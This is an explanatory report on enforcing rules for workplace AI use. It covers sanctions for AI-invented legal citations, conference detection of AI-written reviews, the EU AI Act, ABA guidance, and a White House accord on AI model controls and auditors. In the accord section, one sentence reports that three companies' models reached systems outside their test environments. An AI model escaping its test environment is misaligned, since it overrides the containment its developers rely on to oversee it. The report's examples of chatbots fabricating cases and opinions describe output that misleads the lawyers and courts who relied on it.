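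ICLR used AI detectors only to choose which papers and reviews to look at first. It took action only if one of the senior researchers who oversee reviewing found concrete evidence, such as a reference that does not exist. This protects honest people much better than acting on a detector's score. However, a person who hides AI use but checks the output carefully is unlikely to be penalised. In practice, ICLR therefore enforces its rule against undisclosed use mainly when that use is careless, which many people would consider sensible.

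### Courts and invented citations

Courts have punished misuse of AI for longer than anyone else. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. When challenged, the lawyers had stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

The story was reported worldwide. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, had expected in 2023 that it would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, and two years later called that naive. By then Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, had begun *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. The list contained 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked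 Judges* (2025), and 2,184 on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data.

| Date | Decisions listed | Added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 83 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 163 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 152 |

These entries are decisions, so they leave out an unknown number of filings with invented cases that never led to one. They include judges' warnings as well as penalties. Most of the American entries (885 of 1,492) involve people who represented themselves, and no professional rule binds them. The 587 American entries that involve lawyers are more relevant to how rules change practitioners' conduct. Vaquill AI counted 4 of these in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

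Smaller lists in other countries show a similar pattern. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October 2026.

### Have the penalties slowed the trend?

Three years of fines have plainly not stopped lawyers from filing invented cases. They may still have made it rarer than it would have been, because the number of decisions depends on more than how careful lawyers are:

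decisions = AI-assisted filings × share with an invented case × share that a court notices

The first factor has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Use per person has probably grown faster. The third factor must have grown too, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for and can look up citations with free tools.

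At its 2026 pace, the American count of decisions involving lawyers would reach about 466 for the year, 2.25 times the 2025 figure. If AI-assisted filings doubled and courts became 50% more likely to notice an invented case, decisions would have tripled had the share of filings with an invented case stayed the same, so that share would have fallen by a quarter. If filings instead rose by 50% and detection by 20%, decisions would have risen only 1.8-fold at a constant share, so the share would have risen by a quarter. Nobody has measured filings or detection well enough to tell which estimate is closer.

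More hopefully, the worldwide list grew by about 163 decisions a month in the winter and spring of 2026 and by about 152 a month from May to October. If AI use and detection both kept rising, this roughly flat monthly count means fewer invented cases per AI-assisted filing. But the count could also have levelled off because of the courts' summer break, or because it is limited by how quickly one researcher can add entries. Better software may explain part of any improvement, though in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), AI research tools made for lawyers still gave false or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time.

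The delay between conduct and penalty also makes the evidence harder to interpret. In November 2026, a Delaware judge fined two lawyers $3,000 over a brief from the year before, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Decisions from autumn 2026 therefore partly reflect what lawyers did in 2025.

### What deterrence theory predicts

Deterrence theory goes back to the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria, who argued in 1764 that punishment prevents crime if it is certain, quick and severe enough to outweigh the gain. Criminologists have since found more support for certainty than for severity, because most offenders don't expect to be caught and so hardly think about the sentence.

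In its simplest form, the theory compares the gain *G* from breaking a rule with the penalty *F* multiplied by the chance *p* of paying it. A person who cares only about money breaks the rule if

*G* > *p* × *F*

Suppose a lawyer saves two hours, worth $600, by not looking up the 20 cases in a brief. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American lawyer entries, and the median was $3,000. With a fine of that size, skipping the check saves money on average if the chance of being fined is below 20% ($600 / $3,000). If one unchecked brief in 200 ends in a fine, the expected fine is $15 per brief. At those odds, the fine would have to reach $120,000 to make checking worthwhile, and the largest American one on the list is $110,204.

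So the penalties look too light in most cases, although fines are only part of them. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries. In 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a judge who ended a lawyer's case as a punishment and then ordered him to pay his opponents nearly $39,000. Lawyers probably fear losing clients and being named in the newspapers more than they fear court penalties.

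Certainty is the interesting part. An invented case is about the easiest breach of an AI rule to detect, because anybody can look it up and the other side is paid to. Lawyers ought to be afraid of filing one. Many of them simply don't believe there is a fake in the brief. If each citation from a chatbot has a 2% chance of being false, a lawyer who spot-checks one will nearly always find it sound. But the chance that at least one of 20 is false is

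1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33

or one in three. A lawyer who underestimates that figure will also underestimate the chance of a fine, however strict the judge. Telling lawyers how often the errors occur might therefore deter them more than raising the fine.

The speed of penalties varies a lot: ICML caught and punished people while the review process was still running, while courts can take a year. A slow penalty does less to change the behaviour of the person penalised, and some people repeat the error anyway. Vaquill AI lists a lawyer who was fined along with his firm in 2025 and fined again in 2026 over a brief that misdescribed a case. The second time, the judge noted that he had already paid for "this exact type of error".

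Monitoring and penalties work through the motivation part of COM-B, so they depend on people weighing up the consequences. They do nothing for someone without time or a decent tool. That may be one reason punishment was a fairly weak predictor of compliance in the research on security policies.

### Firms that already had a policy

Several of the lawyers in trouble worked at firms whose rules should have prevented the problem. The American firm Buchalter barred its lawyers from using generative AI unless its AI committee had approved the product. One of its associates pasted parts of a brief into Microsoft's Copilot to improve the wording and did not notice that Copilot had added cases. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* reports his explanation, which the firm passed on to the court. He thought of the task as editing, so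 he may not have realised that the policy applied.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who knew the rules but filed a brief with quotations that did not appear in the cases he cited. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned of the false quotations, he removed the quotation marks but left the incorrect account of the cases in place. The court fined him $2,500.

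In both cases the firm escaped a penalty. In February 2025 a federal judge also spared a firm because it had rules that should have barred the conduct, but fined the lawyers who signed the brief, according to The Washington Times (2025). That is fair to a firm that has made a real effort. But if a written policy is enough to protect a firm, the firm has a reason to write one and less reason to find out whether anyone follows it.

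Other judges do hold the firm responsible. Loudon's *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* (2026) reports that a New York appeal court imposed $10,500 in sanctions on a lawyer and his firm in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that a judge ordered a lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers as a lesson to them.

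These cases can't show whether policies help. Charlotin's list does not record which firms had a policy, and a firm whose policy worked would not appear on it.

### Making the breach harder

Some employers would rather prevent breaches than punish them. They usually start by supplying an approved tool that people can sign in to with their work account. They can then block other chatbots on their networks and on the laptops and phones they manage. They can also install software that scans text as people paste it into a website, and warns them or blocks the paste if the text looks confidential.

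There seems to be no good before-and-after measurement of how monitoring and penalties affect staff who use AI. In the experiment with online freelancers, making the text harder to copy seemed to lower AI use a little, but many people got around this.

Larger obstacles can push people towards substitutes, as happened with opioids. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin changed the pill so that people could not crush and snort it. Sacks, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2019), in *Can Policy Affect Initiation of Addictive Substance Use?*, recount that use and misuse of OxyContin fell, but many users switched to heroin and overdoses soared. Buchmueller and Carey found a milder shift where a state made doctors check its database. Residents got more of their opioids from prescribers in other states, by about a third of a standard deviation. Staff who can't reach a chatbot on the office network may likewise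 turn to their phones, so blocking public tools makes most sense once the approved one is good enough that staff don't miss them.

People can also misread a control as a sign that whatever it allows is safe. Many states have capped the length of a patient's first opioid prescription, most often at seven days. Sacks and colleagues found that the caps made long prescriptions rarer but new prescriptions 4% more common, so new patients received 6% more opioids in total. They suggest that doctors may have taken the cap to mean that short prescriptions were safe. Similarly, if an employer lets staff paste documents into AI tools up to a certain level of confidentiality, more people could paste documents just below that level.

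The obvious control for invented citations, a program that looks up every case before a lawyer can file, would have caught only some of the errors in *Mata*. Charlotin's entry for that case lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven real cases that the brief misrepresented. A program can confirm that a case exists, but somebody has to read the case to know whether it supports the argument.

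### What enforcement costs

Harsh penalties give people a reason to hide what they did. The opinions in these cases describe many lawyers who made things worse by covering up, including one in Colorado who blamed an intern. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that a California lawyer called the errors in a brief "minor" and "typographical" and later suggested that they came from copying out handwritten notes. In response to such conduct, two federal appeals courts wrote in 2026 that they would probably, or might, have imposed lighter penalties if the lawyers had admitted what they did. Employers could encourage honesty in a similar way by promising not to discipline anyone who reports their own upload of confidential text within a day, when there may still be time to have it deleted.

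Of the harms monitoring can do, false accusation depends most on the detection method. Agarwal and colleagues estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that their markers wrongly flagged any review under the ban. If 40,000 reviews were under the ban, an ordinary detector that wrongly flags 2% of human text would have flagged about 800 honest ones, more than the 795 reviews ICML caught. The markers work only because ICML controlled the documents that reviewers read, and few employers have that control.

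ICML's penalties still harmed innocent people. Rejected papers had co-authors who had broken no rule and may not have known what their colleague was doing. Other papers lost reviews, and the organisers had to find new reviewers at short notice. Group punishment probably makes co-authors watch one another, but it would be hard to defend in a workplace.

To know whether staff paste client data into a chatbot, an employer has to read what they type, which can include questions about their health and complaints about their manager. In 2022, Ravid, White and colleagues pooled 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, while monitored workers reported more stress. Workers minded less when the employer was open about the monitoring and kept it limited. An employer could record only which tools people use, but it would then miss the breaches it most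 wants to find.

Somebody also has to follow up what the monitoring finds. At ten minutes each, the 1,300 alerts that one Australian operator's software raised in a month would take about 217 hours, which is more than one full-time employee works in a month. If nobody follows up the alerts, staff soon learn that breaches have no consequences, and the employer has paid for surveillance without deterring breaches.

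## Can regulation rely on employers to guide their staff?

Regulation can rely on employers when staff mistakes would also harm the employer and an outsider sometimes checks what staff do. The main AI schemes in December 2026 leave a great deal to employers and involve very little checking. Research on factories and other hazardous workplaces suggests that a legal duty to plan improves conduct for some years, and that inspections improve it further.

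### Employers' duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in August 2024, defines a "deployer" as any person or organisation that uses an AI system in its work, which includes most employers whose staff use chatbots. Article 4 has applied to deployers since February 2025. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Under the European Commission's guidance, employers did not need certificates or tests of staff knowledge and could simply keep an internal record of training.

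In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing Article 4's AI literacy duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and kept a softer duty, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that employers must still take measures to support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a given level. The change is probably smaller than it sounds, because the old text required only their best efforts. Article 4 has never required employers to write an AI usage rule.

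Article 26 is more demanding, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. An employer using such software must follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, though it can organise that oversight as it sees fit. Employers that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

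Article 26 was due to apply to employers from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed it six days before that date. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the new deadlines among the changes that companies should deal with first. Until December 2027, Article 4 is the main provision of the Act governing how a recruiter uses a ranking tool, although data-protection and discrimination law still apply. Even after that, Article 26 will usually not cover an analyst who pastes a confidential report into a chatbot.

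### American lawyers and AI developers

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's release. Under the opinion, a firm's managing lawyers must set clear policies on permitted uses of generative AI. Supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that people comply, and the firm must train its staff. Lawyers also need a client's informed consent before they enter confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard sentence in the client's contract is not enough.

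The ABA cannot discipline anyone, but its opinion carries weight with those who can, because it interprets model rules on which nearly every state bases its own binding rules. Under the model rules, managers must make reasonable efforts to prevent breaches. They are also responsible for a colleague's breach if they ordered or approved it, or if they knew about it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. A partner can therefore reduce the risk of being held responsible for a colleague's breach by not checking for breaches, even though this may violate the duty to make reasonable efforts.

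The third scheme concerns how AI companies control their own models, so the practitioners are the engineers and researchers who train those models. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on what models can do, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments.

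The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed several with the government. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the board committee's first review by the same day. All of this remains voluntary, though Trump called the accord morally binding. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

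### The case for leaving it to employers

Supporters of relying on employers argue that managers have a fair idea whether their staff can use a chatbot safely for a particular task, which a regulator cannot know. A single rule for translators, claims handlers and radiographers would be too strict for one group and too lax for another. Employers can also test a rule on one team before applying it to everybody.

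Employers can also change their rules faster than legislators can. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from the Commission's proposal to its publication on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), which was quick for European legislation. A firm can take a chatbot off its approved list in an afternoon. This is presumably why Formal Opinion 512 sets out principles rather than listing approved products.

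Employers also have more direct authority over staff than any regulator does. They set the tasks, supply the software and decide who gets promoted. Danish workers whose employers encouraged chatbots used them far more than other workers did.

Supporters of the White House accord add that self-regulation can lead to legislation. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, though one that leaves questions open. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* also favours industry self-regulation, provided independent parties can assess whether companies keep their commitments. BBB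 National Programs runs such schemes and would gain from more of them, but its condition is reasonable.

### Management-based regulation

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) worked out when a regulator should leave the details to firms. They observed that a regulator can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts or when it produces a result.

| Type of regulation | What the regulator fixes | When it works best | An AI example |
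|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | The method | Firms are alike | Every law firm must run its citations through a checking program |
| Performance-based | The result | Results are easy to measure | A court fines anyone who files an invented case |
| Management-based | The planning | Firms differ and results are hard to measure | Each firm must assess its own AI risks and write rules to match |

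Food safety is one example of management-based regulation. American regulators require food processors to work out where contamination could enter and how to stop it there.

Most workplace AI use belongs in the last row, because firms differ greatly and nobody can tell from a finished report whether its author leaked the source material. Invented citations belong in the second row, so a court that punishes them has little need to know the firm's policy.

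A regulator chooses the third approach because it cannot see results, so it also cannot easily see whether the approach is working. Coglianese and Lazer thought that where a firm's interests differ from the public's, a regulator may have to require the firm to carry out its plan as well as write one, and check that it does.

*Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) tested the approach in the 14 American states that had by then required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. Most of these states did not require factories to carry out their plans. Bennear used a national register of toxic releases to compare changes at about 31,000 manufacturing plants in these states and elsewhere. Plants that had to plan cut their releases by about 30% more than the others, and the difference lasted about six years.

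That is an impressive result for a duty to plan, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Plants report their own figures to the register, so the duty might have changed what they reported as well as how much they polluted. In an earlier study, de Marchi and Hamilton also found that large falls reported to the same register did not always match readings from nearby government air monitors.

The effect faded after six years, perhaps because plants had used up their cheap improvements or because plants elsewhere had caught up. The more important doubt for an AI rule is that planning probably does more good when it uncovers savings. A factory that studies its solvents often finds that it can save money by buying less of them. An employer that studies its staff's chatbot use may find mainly that they should spend longer checking, which costs money.

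### Policies that stay on paper

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave the classic account of decoupling. Organisations need to look legitimate to regulators, customers and investors, so they adopt the structures expected of a respectable organisation. These structures often get in the way of the work. An organisation can look legitimate and still get its work done by keeping the structures and letting people work as before.

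Meyer and Rowan's account also predicts that such organisations will avoid monitoring, because an inspection would expose the gap between policy and practice, and that managers will rely on everyone's good faith instead. If the account is right, a regulator who asks only for a policy will get policies from the firms that need them least and from the firms that ignore them. An employer that has a polished AI policy but doesn't know how many people follow it fits this prediction, though it may just be short of time.

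Surgery is a good example of paper compliance. In an international pilot, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after hospitals began using a safety checklist. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one, and they reported figures well above 90%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals introduced a checklist with the three months after. The death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that chance could explain.

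Either the checklist does less than the pilot suggested, or staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks, or three months was too short to show an effect. Critics of the study made the last two points, and both matter for AI rules. A regulator who saw only the reported compliance would have concluded that the reform was complete.

Some employers also have a reason to prefer a rule that fails. Take an invented firm whose 500 staff could each save an hour a week by not checking AI output. Over 46 weeks, at $60 an hour, the firm saves

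500 × 46 × $60 = $1.38 million

Suppose the unchecked errors cost $3 million a year, of which the firm bears $0.5 million and clients bear the rest without noticing. The firm is $0.88 million better off, and everyone together is $1.62 million worse off. The firm may sincerely want its staff to check, but not enough to hire somebody to make sure they do. This problem mostly disappears when the firm bears most of the loss itself, as it does if it leaks its own designs.

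The accord's signatories have a stronger form of the same conflict, since they sell the models they have promised to restrain. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A serious accident would, however, hurt their reputation and invite legislation. The chemical industry was in a similar position after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and American manufacturers adopted a voluntary code called Responsible Care. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did. The code at that time had no outside audits or real penalties, whereas the accord at least includes auditors.

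### What an outside inspection adds

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) reports an unusually good test of outside checks. California's workplace safety agency chose some employers in hazardous industries at random for inspection, so the inspected firms were not simply the dangerous ones. The researchers compared injury claims at 409 inspected workplaces with those at 409 matched workplaces that the agency could have picked but didn't.

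Injuries fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and injury costs fell 26% more. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close. They estimated savings of roughly $350,000 per inspection over five years, far more than an inspection costs. The study may understate what an inspection system achieves, because firms in the comparison group also knew that an inspector might come.

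This test is relevant here because California has required nearly every employer since 1991 to have a written programme for preventing injuries. Both groups were therefore already required to write a policy, and the 9.4% is the effect of adding an inspection.

In *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, Mendeloff and colleagues (2012) found that inspectors often only asked to see a firm's written safety programme. Where they cited a firm only for not having one, the average penalty was about $150 and injuries did not clearly improve. In about 5% of inspections, they found a specific failure, such as not training workers or not investigating accidents. Injury rates at those firms fell by more than 20% over the next two years. These firms were not a random sample, and some would have improved anyway after a bad year. Even so, inspectors who only read a firm's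 AI policy are unlikely to achieve much.

An AI inspector would have a harder job than a safety inspector. A safety inspector can see that a saw has no guard, but an AI inspector can check past prompts only if the employer kept them. Routine duties in Article 26, such as keeping logs, may therefore be among the most useful.

### What a regulator could demand

The table compares six things a regulator could demand from an employer with 1,000 office staff. The costs are invented to give a sense of scale, with staff time valued at $60 an hour and an outside auditor's at $200.

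| Demand | What it would reveal about conduct | Yearly cost | Where it applies now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Nothing, except that a rule exists | $2,400 (40 hours of drafting) | ABA opinion |
| Proof of training | Who attended | $60,000 (an hour each) | ABA opinion and, loosely, Article 4 |
| Measured adherence | How often staff follow the rule, if the work leaves a trace | $4,000 (200 documents, 20 minutes each) | None of the three schemes |
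| Incident reports | Some of the serious failures | $6,000 (ten reports, ten hours each) | Article 26, from December 2027 |
| Technical controls | What staff attempt on the firm's own systems | $120,000 (software at $10 a person a month) | The accord, for AI models |
| Outside audit | Whatever the auditor samples | $60,000 (300 hours) | The accord |

No scheme requires employers to measure adherence, although doing so gives the most information about conduct for its price. If 60% of 200 randomly chosen documents pass, the true rate is probably within seven points of 60%. Detecting a six-point improvement reliably would take about 1,060 documents each time, or $21,200, which is still about a third of the cost of the training. But an employer that marks its own work may report figures like Ontario's, so the regulator or an auditor should choose the documents and re-mark some of them.

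Regulators like proof of training because it is easy to file. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, studied efforts to promote more women and black Americans into management at 708 American workplaces. Training was among the least effective measures. Making particular people responsible for the result, through a committee or a dedicated post, worked best. This is mildly encouraging for the accord's internal teams, although promotions are very different from AI safety.

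Incident reports are easy to misread, because

reports = incidents × share that somebody notices × share that somebody reports

A firm that files ten incident reports may be more careful than one that files none. Regulators who punish every reported incident will receive fewer reports and learn less. Technical controls, such as usage logs, miss AI use on private phones.

An outside audit can cover any of the other five, but only if the auditor is free to report bad news. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had long chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. For a random set of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely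 to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories used to. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help design a company's controls, agree to examine only a few of them and then issue a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the Gujarat results suggest she is right.

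### What the lag means for compliance dates

Deadlines work well for things people do once. Nearly two-thirds of ICLR's papers carried an AI declaration about a month after the organisers asked for one, and six large companies can each hire an auditor in four weeks. But checking every AI-assisted document is a habit, and a deadline can only set the day people are supposed to start.

The accord's dates are all of the first kind. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's commitment to have minimum standards "in place" by 31 January 2027. The board committees must meet by the same day, so they may be reviewing standards adopted only hours earlier. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet every date without any outsider having checked whether its engineers follow the controls.

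An employer can plan for Article 26 by working backwards from 2 December 2027. The trials of ways to reduce low-value medical care followed doctors for a median of 287 days. To allow that long for training and feedback to work, an employer would need to start them by 18 February 2027, having already written the rule and measured current practice. Some of the programmes in those trials may have reached their full effect sooner, so February is a cautious date.

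The 16-month postponement will leave staff readier for the new duties if employers use the time to write rules and measure conduct. If employers wait for the deadline, the lag between issuing rules and changing practice will start 16 months later. German firms have been slow to adopt AI policies, which suggests that many will wait. A regulator could avoid this by setting separate dates for issuing the rule, first measuring adherence, and reaching a level of adherence chosen after that measurement.

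The lag also bears on a claim that appears in many risk registers, the lists of dangers that firms keep and mark as dealt with or not. A firm may mark "staff leak data to chatbots" as covered because it has a policy. If each breach is equally harmful, the share of the harm that the policy removes is

(adherence now − adherence before) / (1 − adherence before)

For a firm that starts at 55%, publishing a rule might raise adherence to about 59%, as printed guidelines do in medicine. That removes

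(0.59 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.09

or 9% of the harm. Education and feedback together might bring adherence to 63% and remove 18%. To halve the harm, the firm would need 77.5%. At the 3.2 points a year in Balas and Boren's review, getting there would take seven years. At the pace of the New York dental clinic after checks on opioid prescriptions became compulsory, it would take about six months. The wording of the policy could be the same in both cases.

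American prosecutors already look beyond whether a company has a policy. When they decide how to deal with a company that has broken the law, Department of Justice guidance tells them to consider whether its compliance programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. Since September 2024 the guidance has covered companies' use of AI. A firm could show whether its AI rule works in practice by reporting adherence before and after the rule was introduced, with the date of each measurement.
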